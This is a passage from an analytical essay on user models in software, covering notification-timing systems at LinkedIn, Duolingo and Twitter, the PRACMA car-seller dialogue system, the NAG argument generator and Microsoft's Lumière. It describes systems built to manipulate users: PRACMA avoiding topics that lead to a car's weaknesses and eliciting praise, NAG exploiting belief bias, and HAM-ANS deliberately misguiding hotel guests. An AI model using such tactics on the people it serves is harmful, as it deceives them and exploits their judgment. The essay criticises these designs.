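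With invented values for the curve, a member who has just visited might have a 33 per cent chance of returning within four hours unprompted and a 45 per cent chance with a notification, so ΔF is 0.12. After 21 hours away, the unprompted chance falls to 8 per cent and ΔF rises to 0.37. In the live test, LinkedIn divided ΔF by the unprompted chance and compared the result with a threshold. In this example the ratio rises from about 0.4 to 4.6, so the rule strongly favours members who were unlikely to visit unprompted. Some of them may have been busy, and others may have lost interest.

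The test covered less urgent notifications, such as connections' birthdays, which in this system could change only the number on the app's icon, a milder interruption than a message on the lock screen. Over a week, the system increased visits by 1.86 per cent compared with sending notifications immediately, and increased visits in which members looked at their notifications by 6.19 per cent. The share of notifications that members clicked rose by 2.51 per cent. The team interprets this as better timing, and fewer badly timed notifications would benefit members. But the test measured only use of the app, so it doesn't show whether members wanted to be there.

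Yuan and colleagues also give a version that limits annoyance. It maximises the total ΔF while keeping clicks above a minimum and the number of notifications below a cap. The solution is to send a notification whenever

ΔF + κ₁ × P(click) > κ₂

where κ₁ is the weight on clicks and κ₂ is in effect the price of sending. That price is the same for every user at every moment. In the 1999 formula, the equivalent price changes whenever the user turns from browsing to writing.

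Pinterest has used machine learning to decide how many emails and notifications to send each person. In the talk *Notification Volume Optimization @ Pinterest*, Zhao presents the goals as a better user experience and more engagement across the site. Zhao's wording combines these into a single project, though the browsing user in the example above shows that they can conflict.

### Duolingo's reminders

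*A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020) describes how the language-learning app Duolingo chooses its daily practice reminders. The app uses a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among the same options and gradually favours those that succeed most often. According to Duolingo's blog, the options are pre-written reminders, and a reminder succeeds when the user completes a lesson.

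Counting completed lessons would overrate reminders that go only to learners who would practise anyway, so Duolingo's algorithm compares each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner. Suppose that 81 per cent of learners complete a lesson after a reminder about their long streak of daily practice, but 80 per cent of similar learners do so after any other reminder. Suppose also that a reminder sent to beginners raises their rate from 30 to 34 per cent. The beginners' reminder is more effective, although a smaller share of its recipients practise.

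The team analysed about 200 million reminders from a 34-day period. They found that a reminder works better when the learner has not seen it recently, so the algorithm demotes a recently used one and lets it recover over time. To estimate how quickly a reminder becomes persuasive again, they used the same forgetting curve that Duolingo uses in teaching to measure how well people learn words.

Duolingo reports that within weeks more learners completed lessons more often, and that tens of thousands of new learners returned. Duolingo's objective is much closer to the user's own than LinkedIn's is, since people install the app to learn a language. But the algorithm gets the same reward for a completed lesson however the reminder brought it about. Duolingo jokes on its blog that most people have probably "felt a bit guilty" about swiping a reminder away. If a reminder worked by making people feel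 guilty, the algorithm would learn to send it more often, and on some definitions that would be manipulation even though the learner wants to practise.

### Richer models of the user since 2025

Recent systems use more information about the user but have a similar objective. *Large Scalable Cross-Domain Graph Neural Networks for Personalized Notification at LinkedIn* (2025) describes a neural network that combines information from several domains into a numerical summary of each member. LinkedIn used these summaries to help decide whether to send notifications. A live test compared the new system, on 6 per cent of notification traffic, with the existing system, on a control group of 8 per cent. Visits rose, which LinkedIn attributes to notifications that were probably more personal and better timed.

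*HGenPush* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative model from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, that chooses a video or creator for each notification. Its inputs include the videos a person has watched over long and short periods, the notifications they have received and clicked, and their age and gender. Because a click shows initial interest rather than satisfaction, the team also trains the model on what people do after clicking. The main result is still a measure of use, a 0.181 per cent rise in daily active users (people who open the app on a given day).

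These systems mostly choose from a stock of existing posts, videos or templates, which limits how often they have something to send. An AI assistant that messages people unprompted could write a new message whenever it judged them free to read one. If it followed the operator's rule, it would send many more empty messages, because the rule requires only that the user is likely to open them.

### Do annoyed users leave?

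A defender of these systems could argue that operators must avoid annoying people, because annoyed people turn off notifications or delete the app. If this deterrent were strong enough, the operator's rule for sending notifications would come close to the one the user would choose, without anyone intervening.

The best evidence comes from Twitter. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, point out that a system that counts only immediate opens will always send, because a user might open a notification that arrives but can't open one that doesn't. They built a system that also counts future opens. Its user model tracks streaks, the number of notifications in a row that a person has opened or ignored. People are more likely to open the next notification after opening several in a row, and less likely after ignoring several.

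In this system, the value of sending a notification is

p × (1 + value after an open) + (1 − p) × (value after an ignored notification)

where p is the chance of an open and the values count expected future opens, with distant ones weighted less. Suppose these values are 5 after an open, 4.2 after an ignored notification and 4.5 if the system sends nothing. Sending is then worth 4.2 + 1.8p, which is better than silence only if p is above 0.17. Concern for the future has given the operator a reason to hold back. But it counts annoyance only when annoyance reduces opens, so a person who resents every notification and opens them all costs the operator nothing.

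The team did not know how much of the pattern was causal, because someone who ignores notifications on weekdays and opens them at weekends would produce streaks without any change in trust. They therefore tested the system in a 33-day experiment with several assumed causal shares, from 20 to 60 per cent. The table compares the results with Twitter's existing system, which sent a notification when the predicted chance of an open passed a set threshold.

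| Policy | Notifications sent | Share opened | Daily active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything, usual daily limit | +16.78% | −11.97% | +0.41% |
| Send everything, limit raised by two | +24.95% | −15.52% | +0.50% |
| Count future opens, 20% causal, limit raised by two | −5.79% | +7.96% | +0.20% |
| Count future opens, 40% causal, usual limit | −13.08% | +14.48% | −0.34% |
| Count future opens, 60% causal, limit raised by one | −12.65% | +14.72% | −0.22% |

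The 20 per cent policy improved on the existing system in every column, which supports the defence, and O'Brien and colleagues regard it as the best policy they tested. But sending everything brought in more daily users than any policy that held notifications back. With the same daily limit, sending everything meant about a third more notifications than under the 20 per cent policy and gained 0.3 percentage points more daily users. The number of people who allowed notifications barely changed under any policy, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

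Perhaps 33 days is too short for annoyance to build up. The number of people allowing notifications did drift down as Twitter raised the limit, and O'Brien and colleagues say that such changes are rare and therefore hard to detect. They also acknowledge that what matters most to the company may be whether someone still uses the platform a year later. But an operator that judges its notifications by daily users over a month would see a reason to send more. Losing annoyed users may well hurt the operator in the long run, but this restrains it only if it measures the loss and is willing to give up visits now to avoid it.

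Operators have good reason to cut notifications that achieve nothing. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement, by targeting those that changed what people did rather than those they were likely to click. This spares people messages that have no effect on them, but it still allows messages with no useful content if they produce a visit.

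In the invented example, the operator would withhold the empty message from a browsing user only if the penalty for annoyance rose from 1 to more than 4. It would then withhold the useful message too, because the user is equally likely to open both. The penalty can block only the empty message if users can tell the two apart before opening them. If a preview lowered the chance of opening the empty message to 0.20, any penalty between 2 and 4 would block it and let the useful one through. A number on an app's icon gives no such preview, since users have to open the app to find out what the number refers to.

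### Habits and off switches

Priorities does not need to change its users, because it estimates how urgent other people's messages are and when the user is free. It could still affect their habits, since people who trust the alerts may check their email less often. Each alert would then be more valuable, because the user would otherwise take longer to see the message. This is a concern only if the estimates of urgency are poor.

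Twitter's system does count on changing the user. It withholds weak notifications to keep the person in the habit of opening later ones. In the influence diagrams described earlier, this would be an arrow from the decision to the habit and another from the habit to the objective. O'Brien and colleagues describe the habit as trust that the platform will send relevant content, but they note that people can open a notification without getting any value from it. The trust serves users only as long as the content is relevant. Duolingo also wants to build a habit, but most learners are presumably trying to build it themselves.

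Priorities showed users its estimates by listing messages in order of criticality. Users could also train the classifier on their own mail and choose what the system did with urgent messages. The main controls for app notifications are much cruder. Users can agree to receive them, dismiss one, or block them all.

In the example, the user can only switch all notifications on or off, which lets the operator send many empty messages. Suppose the app interrupts the user only while they are browsing, so a useful message is worth +2 to them and an empty one −1. Keeping notifications on is then worthwhile as long as more than one in three is useful, so the operator can send nearly two empty messages for every useful one without giving the user a reason to switch them off.

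## PRACMA: a Bayesian user model built for a car seller

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Saarbrücken, Germany, built PRACMA, a dialogue system that could play either the seller or the potential buyer of a used car. The seller's interests openly conflict with the buyer's. As the seller, PRACMA forms a model of the buyer "even while using this model to manipulate the buyer's impressions", according to Jameson, Kipper and colleagues (1994) in *Cooperating to Be Noncooperative*. As the buyer, it tries to judge the car realistically despite the seller's biased account.

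The buyer's and seller's interests conflict only partly, since both want a productive conversation. But the buyer wants the best possible information about the car, while the seller wants to sell it whether or not it suits the buyer.

### The buyer's values as a tree

To predict how a buyer will react to a fact, PRACMA needs a model of what the buyer cares about. *Adaptive Provision of Evaluation-Oriented Information* (Jameson, Schäfer and colleagues, 1995) bases this model on multi-attribute utility theory, a standard method in decision analysis. The buyer's overall evaluation of a car branches into dimensions such as reliability and safety, and these branch into attributes such as mileage and the time until the next official inspection. Each branch has a weight between 0 and 1, and each level of an attribute has a value between 0 and 10. In the published example, a mileage below 10,000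 scores 10, one in the 40,000s scores 3 and one in the 80,000s scores 0.

An attribute's importance is the product of the weights on the branches leading to it. If reliability has a weight of 0.3, and mileage has a weight of, say, 0.2 within reliability, mileage has an importance of 0.06. The evaluation of the whole car is the sum of each attribute's value times its importance.

Few people evaluate cars this way. Jameson and his co-workers say it only needs to be useful for the system to act as if the buyer did, and that any such scheme is a rough approximation.

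### What a remark will do to the buyer

Suppose the seller is considering the remark "Its mileage is 40,000". PRACMA predicts the evaluation shift, which is the change in the buyer's evaluation of the car once they hear the fact:

evaluation shift = importance of the attribute × (value of the actual level − value of the level the buyer expected)

If mileage has an importance of 0.06, a buyer who expected a mileage in the 80,000s shifts by 0.06 × (3 − 0) = +0.18, and a buyer who expected less than 10,000 shifts by 0.06 × (3 − 10) = −0.42. The same true remark can therefore help or hurt the seller, depending on what the buyer expected. It can also have almost no effect, because someone who knows that a car is a few weeks old learns almost nothing from hearing that its mileage is low, however much they care about mileage.

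The seller doesn't know the buyer's weights or expectations, so PRACMA builds a small Bayesian network for each remark it might make. One node represents the weight this buyer gives to reliability, and another represents the weight that customers in general give to mileage within reliability. Together they determine a probability distribution over how important mileage is to this buyer. Another branch starts from the mileage the buyer probably expected. The two branches meet in a node for the evaluation shift. In the published example, the network gave a low probability to the remark moving the buyer's evaluation by more than about 0.1 in either direction on a scale from 0 to 10.

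PRACMA predicts the shift in the buyer's evaluation directly. Predicting the evaluation before and after a remark and then subtracting would exaggerate the uncertainty. Suppose the buyer's value for mileage rises from 2 to 3, and the importance of mileage lies somewhere between 0.02 and 0.10 (invented numbers). Mileage then contributes between 0.04 and 0.20 to the evaluation before the remark and between 0.06 and 0.30 after it. If the system treated these as unrelated estimates, the change could be anything from −0.14 to +0.26. But the importance is the same in both, so the change must lie between +0.02 and +0.10. PRACMA can therefore be fairly sure of a remark's effect even when it knows little about the buyer's tastes.

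A seller who could not or would not pay much attention to the conversation could use a quicker method, judging a remark by how it would change the system's own evaluation of a car. The full method also considered whether the buyer understood what a fact implied, for instance that high mileage affects the car's chances of passing its next inspection.

### Learning from "That's good"

The system then treats the buyer's replies as evidence of what the buyer values. In the sample conversation, it asks what kind of car the buyer wants and what the buyer does for a living (teaching), then suggests a Rabbit built in 1990. The buyer asks about the next inspection and says nothing when told it is two years away. The buyer says "That's good" on hearing the mileage.

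The network now infers backwards from the reply. The probability that the evaluation shift was positive rises to almost 1, and the probability that the buyer had expected a higher mileage also rises. So do the estimates of how much this buyer cares about reliability in general and mileage in particular. The estimate for customers in general rises slightly too, so each conversation affects the estimates the seller uses in the next.

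As a simplified example, suppose the probability that reliability matters a lot to a buyer is 0.3, and that 50 per cent of such buyers would praise the mileage, compared with 20 per cent of other buyers. If a buyer praises it, the probability rises to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.14), or 0.52. If the buyer says nothing, it falls to 0.21. PRACMA counted silence as one of the possible reactions, so even a buyer who kept quiet gave the seller information. Questions are evidence too, since people tend to ask about what matters to them.

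PRACMA could also ask for a reaction, for example with "What do you think of that?". To decide whether asking was worthwhile, it measured its uncertainty about a weight by the variance of the weight's probability distribution. It then worked out how much each possible answer would reduce the variance, and averaged the reductions according to how likely each answer was. Jameson and his co-workers point out that the best facts to ask about are good in one respect and bad in another. High horsepower, for example, makes a car sportier but worse for the environment. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to care about sportiness or the environment, and that 80 per cent of sporty buyers would welcome the horsepower but only 10 per cent of environmentally minded ones would. With these invented numbers, one reaction cuts the variance roughly in half on average.

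Professional salespeople told the researchers that they also ask customers about themselves and encourage them to react. A buyer would probably take "What do you think of that?" as politeness or interest.

### A copy of the system plays the buyer

PRACMA's most unusual feature came from its ability to play both buyer and seller. *Predictive Role Taking in Dialog* (Ndiaye and Jameson, 1996) describes how the system, as seller, used this ability to predict what the buyer would say next, a technique called global anticipation feedback. It ran a second complete copy of itself as the buyer, loaded with its current estimates of the real buyer's values and knowledge, and tried out remarks on the copy before making one to the real buyer.

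Ndiaye and Jameson describe in a longer account how the seller scores each remark. The seller takes the expected evaluation shift from the remark alone, with silence worth 0, and adds the value of the copy's response. A question from the copy is worth as much as the seller's best answer to it, and praise for the car has a positive value.

In the paper's example, the seller has just mentioned that the car has back seats and is choosing between three further remarks. The best one taken alone is that the car has four doors. But the copy predicts that after a remark about the car's size, the buyer will ask how many doors it has. The seller could then mention the doors anyway, so the remark about size is the better choice.

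This assumes that the copy has predicted the buyer's question correctly. To allow for error, the seller can also consider other questions that the copy rated almost as highly, and average their values. The remark about size might lead the buyer to ask about fuel consumption, a major weak point of this car. Once the seller includes that possibility, size becomes the worst of the three remarks. The invented values below give the same results.

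| Remark | Taken alone | Plus the most likely question | Plus the average of two likely questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car has four doors | 5 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + (1 + 0)/2 = 5.5 |
| The car's size | 3 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 + (5 − 8)/2 = 1.5 |
| A third remark | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + (2 + 1)/2 = 3.5 |

A plain average treats every question on the shortlist as equally likely, which Ndiaye and Jameson call a rough approximation. In the table, the remark about size is still the best choice if the less likely question in each pair has a probability below one in six. A seller with better estimates would therefore sometimes take the risk.

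The method can also miss responses altogether. If the simulated buyer decides to ask a question, the seller considers only other questions as alternatives, although the real buyer might make a comment instead. The seller can look further ahead, even having the simulated buyer simulate the seller, but each step takes more computing time and concerns moves that are less likely to happen.

The fuel consumption question counts against the seller only because the seller expects the answer to lower the buyer's opinion. If PRACMA could lie freely, the question would do no harm. But PRACMA chose remarks partly for their truth, along with their relevance to the topic, so it gained its advantage largely by influencing which true facts came up. For the buyer, a question about the car's main weakness is probably the most useful one to ask. An assistant that used the buyer's utilities could run the same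 simulation and mention size because it might prompt that question.

Ndiaye and Jameson observe that whether the buyer asks about a strong or a weak attribute matters a lot to an uncooperative seller but much less to a cooperative one.

### Praise, and the buyer's defence

In a footnote, Ndiaye and Jameson argue that praise from the buyer is valuable in itself, because buyers who hear themselves praise the car will come to see themselves as liking it and so be more inclined to buy. They cite no study for this, and the effect may be small. But by their reasoning, "That's good" helps the seller both by giving information about the buyer and by making the buyer more inclined to buy.

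A seller who picks the true facts most likely to impress is steering the buyer only by persuasion, which most people expect from a car seller. Avoiding a harmless topic because it might lead to an awkward one is different, because the buyer cannot notice a remark that was never made. Encouraging praise so that buyers talk themselves into liking the car exploits a weakness in judgment. The last two tactics fit the definition of manipulation, and the researchers themselves use the word "manipulate".

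Another footnote explains that the system does not treat the user as an adversary, which is mainly a technical point. A chess program assumes that its opponent will make the most damaging move available, whereas a car buyer asks questions for reasons of their own. PRACMA therefore treats the buyer as a cause of partly predictable events.

The same technique could protect a buyer. Ndiaye and Jameson describe a buyer who prefers a car without air conditioning for environmental reasons. If the buyer asks about air conditioning first, the seller will probably conclude that comfort matters to them and start listing the car's other comfort features. By simulating the seller, the buyer can foresee this and wait to ask until the seller has a more accurate idea of what they want. Ndiaye's 1998 doctoral dissertation on the technique, *Rollenübernahme als Benutzermodellierungsmethode*, covers both the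 seller's predictions about the buyer and the buyer's predictions about the seller. So the researchers developed a version for the weaker side, but a buyer without such a program would have to guess what the seller was thinking.

### The same network as an adviser

The 1995 paper presents PRACMA as a system that helps people reach their own judgments. Jameson and his co-workers group it with four other systems, which recommended library books, news articles, university courses and products such as computers. They say the task of all five is to give a person the information they need to evaluate something, and that supporting this evaluation is the whole purpose of the conversation.

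PRACMA's network predicts how much each fact would raise or lower the buyer's evaluation of the car. An adviser needs these predictions as much as a seller does, to avoid wasting the buyer's time on facts that make no difference to them. Suppose the predicted shifts are +0.3 for the four doors, +0.1 for the mileage and −0.5 for the fuel consumption. An adviser who wanted the buyer to judge well would rank the facts by the size of the shift and mention the fuel consumption first. The seller's ranking differs only in keeping the sign, which puts the doors first and the fuel consumption below saying nothing.

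Jameson and his co-workers do not spell out this choice between ranking by size and ranking by sign, but they do explain the seller's problem. To narrow the conversation to one or more cars, a system has to predict the buyer's overall evaluations, because the buyer will ultimately make the decision.

### True but misleading, and sound but persuasive

Jameson had worked on biased presentation for years before PRACMA. *Impression Monitoring in Evaluation-Oriented Dialog* (Jameson, 1983) examined how a listener's assumed expectations and values affect what a speaker chooses to say. Zukerman and Litman, in *Natural Language Processing and User Modeling*, describe the system he published in 1989, which modelled the standards by which a listener would judge the speaker. The system used them to decide which facts to include and whether to be precise or ambiguous, but never expressed a value judgment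 itself. In their example, a job applicant suspects that the interviewer is prejudiced against people in relationships. Asked about her family situation, she says "I live alone", which is true, instead of the more accurate "I have a boyfriend".

Many people would sympathise with the applicant, since the interviewer should not be judging her on this. The buyer who postpones the question about air conditioning also conceals something to avoid being misjudged. But the technique does not depend on having a good reason. A landlord hiding a damp wall could use the same model of a listener to choose what to leave out.

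At Monash University in Australia, Zukerman, McConachy and Korb built NAG, the Nice Argument Generator, to produce "nice" arguments, meaning ones that are both correct and persuasive. NAG has two Bayesian networks. The normative model contains the system's best knowledge of the subject, and the other contains what the listener presumably believes. *Bayesian Reasoning in an Abductive Mechanism for Argument Generation and Analysis* (Zukerman, McConachy and Korb, 1998) explains that NAG receives a claim to argue for and a target range of belief for each network. It extends the argument until belief in the claim falls within the target range in both networks, then removes any parts the argument doesn't need.

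In one example, NAG argues that a large asteroid rich in iridium struck the Earth about 65 million years ago. At first the listener accepts only one of the possible starting points, and the argument falls short of its target in both networks. After another search, NAG links the claim to a sudden cooling of the climate. The extinction of the dinosaurs and the spread of giant sequoias support this link, and the argument reaches both targets.

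PRACMA considers how true a remark is when choosing what to say, but it doesn't check whether the buyer ends up with an accurate overall view of the car. NAG does check this, at least against its own knowledge, through its normative target. But that target is a range of probabilities, so anyone who set it to run from 0 to 1 would remove the requirement for soundness and leave a system that only persuades.

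NAG's user model also covers errors in reasoning. Korb, McConachy and Zukerman, in *A Cognitive Model of Argumentation*, included three that psychologists had documented:

- belief bias, the tendency to overrate evidence for what one already believes and underrate evidence against it
- overconfidence, which makes likely events seem even likelier and unlikely ones even less likely
- the base rate fallacy, the tendency to ignore how common something is to begin with

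The paper illustrates base-rate neglect with a well-known puzzle. In a city where 15 per cent of the cabs are blue, a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. The probability that it was blue is 0.41, but most people answer 0.8.

A setting called the system attitude determines how far NAG may exploit such errors. Suppose NAG has to convince a professor that Dr. A, a job candidate he already likes, will publish often. Her qualifications and publications are good, but she interviewed badly. In the normative model, this evidence supports a probability of 0.7. The professor's belief bias makes him give the good evidence more weight and the interview less, so the same short argument takes him to 0.9. NAG stops there if the setting permits; otherwise, it has to build a longer argument with more evidence.

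Modelling an error can also lead to a better argument. Another professor sees that Dr. C, a candidate from a weak university, is unlikely to do well, and overconfidently dismisses the rest of the application. To bring him to a probability of 0.7, NAG has to mention Dr. C's ability and book contract as well as the publications and references. The publications and references would have been enough if he were not overconfident. Modelling his mistake leads NAG to give him more information, whereas with Dr. A it could let NAG give less.

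### What nobody tested

None of these papers reports a trial of PRACMA with people deciding whether to buy a car. The researchers used it as a testbed, and their examples show how the calculations work, not whether buyers behave as predicted. They derived the probabilities linking an evaluation shift to a reaction such as "That's good" from an unpublished study of such reactions, and they acknowledge that other probabilities in such a system might rest on the designer's assumptions. Without a trial, we don't know whether the system's estimates of people's weights were accurate, whether anticipation feedback sold more cars, or whether buyers who praised a car became keener on it. Zukerman and Litman say that most early dialogue systems worked on only a few carefully prepared examples, and that nobody seriously evaluated whether adapting to the user was worthwhile.

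In a small web test of NAG, Zukerman and colleagues asked 32 people about the asteroid and related claims before and after showing them an argument. Among those who had started with no opinion or a wrong one, 58 per cent came to the correct view about the asteroid, and 92.5 per cent came to accept that iridium is abundant in asteroids. Only the change about iridium was statistically significant, and the argument had attributed that claim to the Encyclopaedia Britannica. The researchers did not compare NAG's arguments with ones that people had written, and the test does not show whether exploiting a bias makes an argument more persuasive.

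### Inference, aim and control

PRACMA infers more about a person than Lumière or the notification systems did. It estimates how much the buyer cares about each quality of a car, what the buyer expected and already knows, and which question the buyer is likely to ask next. It uses these estimates to maximise the utility of whichever side it plays, seller or buyer.

PRACMA's seller also depends on changing the user more directly than any of the earlier systems did, because its score is the shift in the buyer's opinion. Twitter's system scored higher because of its users' habits, and the invented spreadsheet assistant scored higher because its users never learned, but neither was scored on the change itself.

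The buyer has some control over the conversation because PRACMA lets them speak after each of its remarks, even when it has already planned the next one. The researchers were also adding simulated facial expressions to show how strongly the system was inviting the buyer to speak next. But they describe no way for the buyer to see the estimated weights, correct them or learn why the seller chose a particular remark. The buyer could ask about fuel consumption at any time, and the seller's model would record the question as evidence of what the buyer cares about.

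## Why the designers of the 1990s treated user models as benign

In 1994, PRACMA's builders openly described their car seller as manipulating the buyer. Four years later, in the Lumière paper, Horvitz and colleagues discussed only two harms to users, bad advice and distraction. They did not mention privacy or consider a system that works for anyone but the user. Their stated goal was to choose actions that "optimize the user's expected utility".

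The designers defined a user's needs in terms of benefit to the user. A goal is a task that has the user's attention, and a need is information or an automated action that would reduce the time or effort the goal takes. So an advertisement for a paid feature meets a need only if it makes the user's present task quicker or easier.

Other researchers started from similar assumptions. Rich (1983), in *Users are individuals*, begins with a person and a machine that cooperate on a task. Kass and Finin (1989), in *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems*, consider only systems that try to help users achieve their goals. In their example, a student asks an adviser whether Professor Smith is teaching Expert Systems next semester. The answer is no, but the adviser can also suggest an alternative. If the student wants to take that course with Smith, the adviser can say that Smith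 will teach it next year. A student who just wants the course should hear that Professor Jones is teaching it next semester, and one who just wants to study with Smith should hear what else Smith is teaching. The adviser's only difficulty is working out what the student wants. An adviser under pressure to fill Jones's class would have a reason to mention Jones to all three students, but Kass and Finin do not consider that case.

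The users and builders of the projects that preceded Lumière also wanted the same thing. Horvitz and colleagues list Pathfinder, a diagnostic system that adapted its questions and explanations to a pathologist's expertise, and Vista, which chose what information to display to flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control. Another project inferred airline pilots' goals to decide what to show them. A wrong estimate in any of these systems could delay a diagnosis or hide a warning, and nobody stood to gain from it. Researchers with this background had good reason to see poor inference as the main danger.

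### Seven conditions

The Lumière design is the best evidence of why its researchers treated user models as benign, since they did not argue that such models are safe. The design met seven conditions that together kept the possible harm small. The software enforced some of these conditions and relied on the others being true.

| Condition | How it held in the Lumière/Excel prototype | Built in or assumed |
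|---|---|---|
| The objective is the user's utility | The researchers chose it as the goal, and experts judged what would help | Built in as a goal, but assumed wherever experts judged for the user |
| The user's goals are facts to discover | Help could change the user's competence, but the model had no way for help to change their goals | Assumed |
| Each decision stands alone | The system inferred present needs and did not plan ahead | Built in |
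| People write the variables and can read them | Designers defined events such as "menu surfing" by hand | Built in |
| The system can do very little | It could rank help topics and show them in a window | Built in |
| The user sets the threshold | A slider controlled unprompted help | Built in |
| The system does not learn from compliance | Experts supplied most of the probabilities | True of the prototype, but only for the time being |

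The weakest assumption was that advice would not change the user's goals. The team's own experiment was evidence against it, since people who received wrong advice often abandoned what they were doing to try the features it named. If the system can change what the user wants, "the user's utility" is ambiguous.

Suppose someone wants to draw a chart by hand and values help with that at 5. The system could instead recommend a ready-made template, which 70 per cent of people would accept. They would have valued the template at 2 when they sat down, but they value it at 8 once they have accepted the idea. (These numbers are invented.) If the system uses the goals people arrived with, recommending the template is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which is less than 5, so it helps with the chart. If it uses the goals they end up with, recommending the template is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, so it recommends the template.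 Both calculations use the user's own utilities. Sometimes the template is the better idea, and people are often grateful for advice that changes their minds. But a system scored on the goals people end up with gains whenever it can replace their aims with ones that are easier to satisfy.

Lumière was unlikely to steer its users, because it did not plan ahead. A system that does might accept a worse result today to make the user easier to please next month. The Lumière paper does not discuss such planning, so leaving it out was probably not a deliberate safeguard.

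Designers wrote the variables by hand, which limited what the system could infer about a person. Lumière had a variable for searching through menus but none for gullibility, which someone would have had to add deliberately. The researchers could also watch the inference as it happened. A display showed the stream of events, the probability of each need and the probability that the user would welcome help, though readable variables protect users only if the people reading them are willing to object.

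The small number of possible actions probably did more to protect users. If Microsoft had replaced the user's utilities with its own and changed nothing else, the prototype would still have covered only about 40 problems in Excel. It could have irritated users by pushing a favoured help topic or interrupting too often, but it could hardly have talked them into much. PRACMA's seller could choose among many remarks and respond to each reply, so its objective mattered far more.

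The threshold controlled how often help appeared, but not which topics the window listed. A user who moved the slider to "bother me less" would see fewer windows, but an operator could still have put its preferred topic at the top of each one.

The system did not learn from whether users accepted its suggestions, but this was the least secure of the conditions that made its user model seem benign. Horvitz and colleagues list learning Bayesian models from logs of user activity as ongoing work, along with gaze tracking and conversations about users' goals. Logs can show how people behave when they need help, which improves the system's estimate of whether a user needs it. They can also show which suggestions people accepted, and a system that learns to make suggestions people accept has a new objective, even if it is still documented as maximising the user's utility.

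### What researchers had already written about the risks

Researchers had raised the risks of user models before Lumière began in 1993. Wahlster and Kobsa (1986) discussed social implications in their survey of user modelling in dialogue systems, and again in the extended version, *User Models in Dialog Systems* (Wahlster and Kobsa, 1989).

The designers' definition of a user model is neutral about its purpose. Kass and Finin, who broaden it slightly, define a user model as a source of knowledge containing explicit assumptions about any aspect of the user that may be relevant to how the system behaves. Both a tutor's notes on a pupil and a con artist's notes on a victim fit this definition. Kass and Finin are particularly interested in user models that are separate modules, and they want the knowledge in them to be general enough not to "favor one use at the expense of another". They had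 in mind uses such as supporting a conversation and classifying a new user, but the same generality also makes a module easy to reuse for harmful purposes.

The clearest warning came in a survey by Kobsa (1993), in *User Modeling*. He observed that researchers had applied user modeling almost exclusively to make systems more cooperative, but that it could also help a system pursue "non-cooperative interests". His example was HAM-ANS, a German dialogue system that could help people book hotel rooms. In its non-cooperative mode, it deliberately misguided them to influence which room they chose. Kass and Finin present the same system as an example of care. Before giving a shortened answer, HAM-ANS simulated how the user would interpret it, to make sure it was not so brief that it misled them.

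Kobsa proposed eight guidelines against abuse. Under three of them, users should know that the system models them, that it can be wrong about them, and that it may serve a company's interests. Two would let users inspect and change the model and, where possible, switch it off. Under the other three, researchers and developers should be careful with users' long-term characteristics, should not use goal recognition to decide whether a person's reasons for using a system are admissible, and should make their results accessible to the public.

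Several of Kobsa's guidelines are about privacy. He argues that people cannot decide whether to consent to modelling unless they know about it, and that misuse of lasting characteristics is probably more serious than misuse of passing ones. His guideline on screening covers a risk that the Lumière paper leaves out. Elsewhere in the survey he imagines a database of cancer statistics that infers from people's questions and vocabulary whether they are doctors, actuaries or policy makers, so that it can explain the figures at the right level. An owner who disliked actuaries could use the same inference to turn them away.

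Kobsa acknowledged that a right to inspect a user model might not be worth much, because a general model might contain an enormous number of trivial assumptions in a formal language that is hard to translate into ordinary English. He added that switching the model off might be impossible, because many systems could not hold a coherent conversation without one. Kay's toolkit, UM, showed that inspection was feasible for simpler models. It stored them in text files that belonged to the users, who could edit them as they liked, even to the point of sabotage.

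Kobsa also suggested that people who see a computer system as a company's representative, and not as an objective expert, can protect themselves with their usual strategies. Those strategies would help against a car seller who exaggerates. They would help much less against PRACMA, which avoids harmless topics that might lead to awkward questions, because even a suspicious buyer cannot tell which remarks the system has left out.

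Another project in Kobsa's survey raised a problem that his guidelines do not directly address. Orwant's Doppelgänger, from 1991, was a central server that would constantly gather information about people from their everyday activities at work. Any program could request this information in order to adapt to them. The server would collect it without any indication of how each program would use it, so a person who was happy to share their habits with a calendar might also be sharing them with a program they would have refused.

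### Why the car seller did not change the discussion of help

Horvitz and colleagues, who built Lumière, knew some of the research by PRACMA's builders. They cite Jameson's 1996 survey of how user models handle uncertainty as evidence of growing interest in the field. The citation does not show that they had thought about sellers, and they do not explain why they left sellers out.

One reason is that researchers treated a conflict of interest as a feature of particular conversations. PRACMA could play the seller or the buyer, and HAM-ANS had a non-cooperative mode. Jameson had also built IMP, which answered questions about an apartment and could be biased for or against it, or neutral. In this view, using a help system was another kind of conversation, in which the system's goals happened to match the user's.

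Kass and Finin describe IMP, without objecting to it, as "a cooperative, biased system while appearing to be objective". By "cooperative" they seem to mean that IMP answered questions and gave relevant information. They cannot mean that it served the user's goals, since someone choosing an apartment does not want an informant with a hidden preference. IMP's concealed bias would count as manipulation under the definition used for PRACMA.

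When Kass and Finin worry about bias, it is mainly bias in people. They take an example from Sparck Jones in which a clerk enters information into a system that calculates benefits for retired people. The claimant might withhold or adjust some facts to get more money, and the clerk's own bias might affect the rest, so the system has to allow for both. Asking people directly about their biases would cause serious offence, so the system has to infer them from what people say.

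Researchers also had little evidence that user models were powerful, which made it hard to worry that they might work too well. According to Kobsa, hardly anyone in the 1980s had tested whether they were useful. He was encouraged by a few newer studies, in which adaptive systems helped people find information faster or understand a text better. All of these measured benefits to the user. But in 1990 Allen had asked people to predict which newspaper articles others would find interesting, and the results made him doubt whether even humans could predict such preferences. In *User Modeling and User Interfaces*, Hollan (1990) argued that designers could achieve some of what they wanted from user models by modelling the subject and the task, and by letting people tailor the system themselves.

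Microsoft's business may have mattered too. The company had no obvious income from getting someone to accept one suggestion over another.

### Right about Lumière, less so about its successors

The designers' view was accurate for the systems they built. The harm they worried about most was advice that distracts people, and the Office Assistant became notorious for it. The later dispute over why the Assistant fell short was also about the quality of its guesses and interruptions, which were its real problem.

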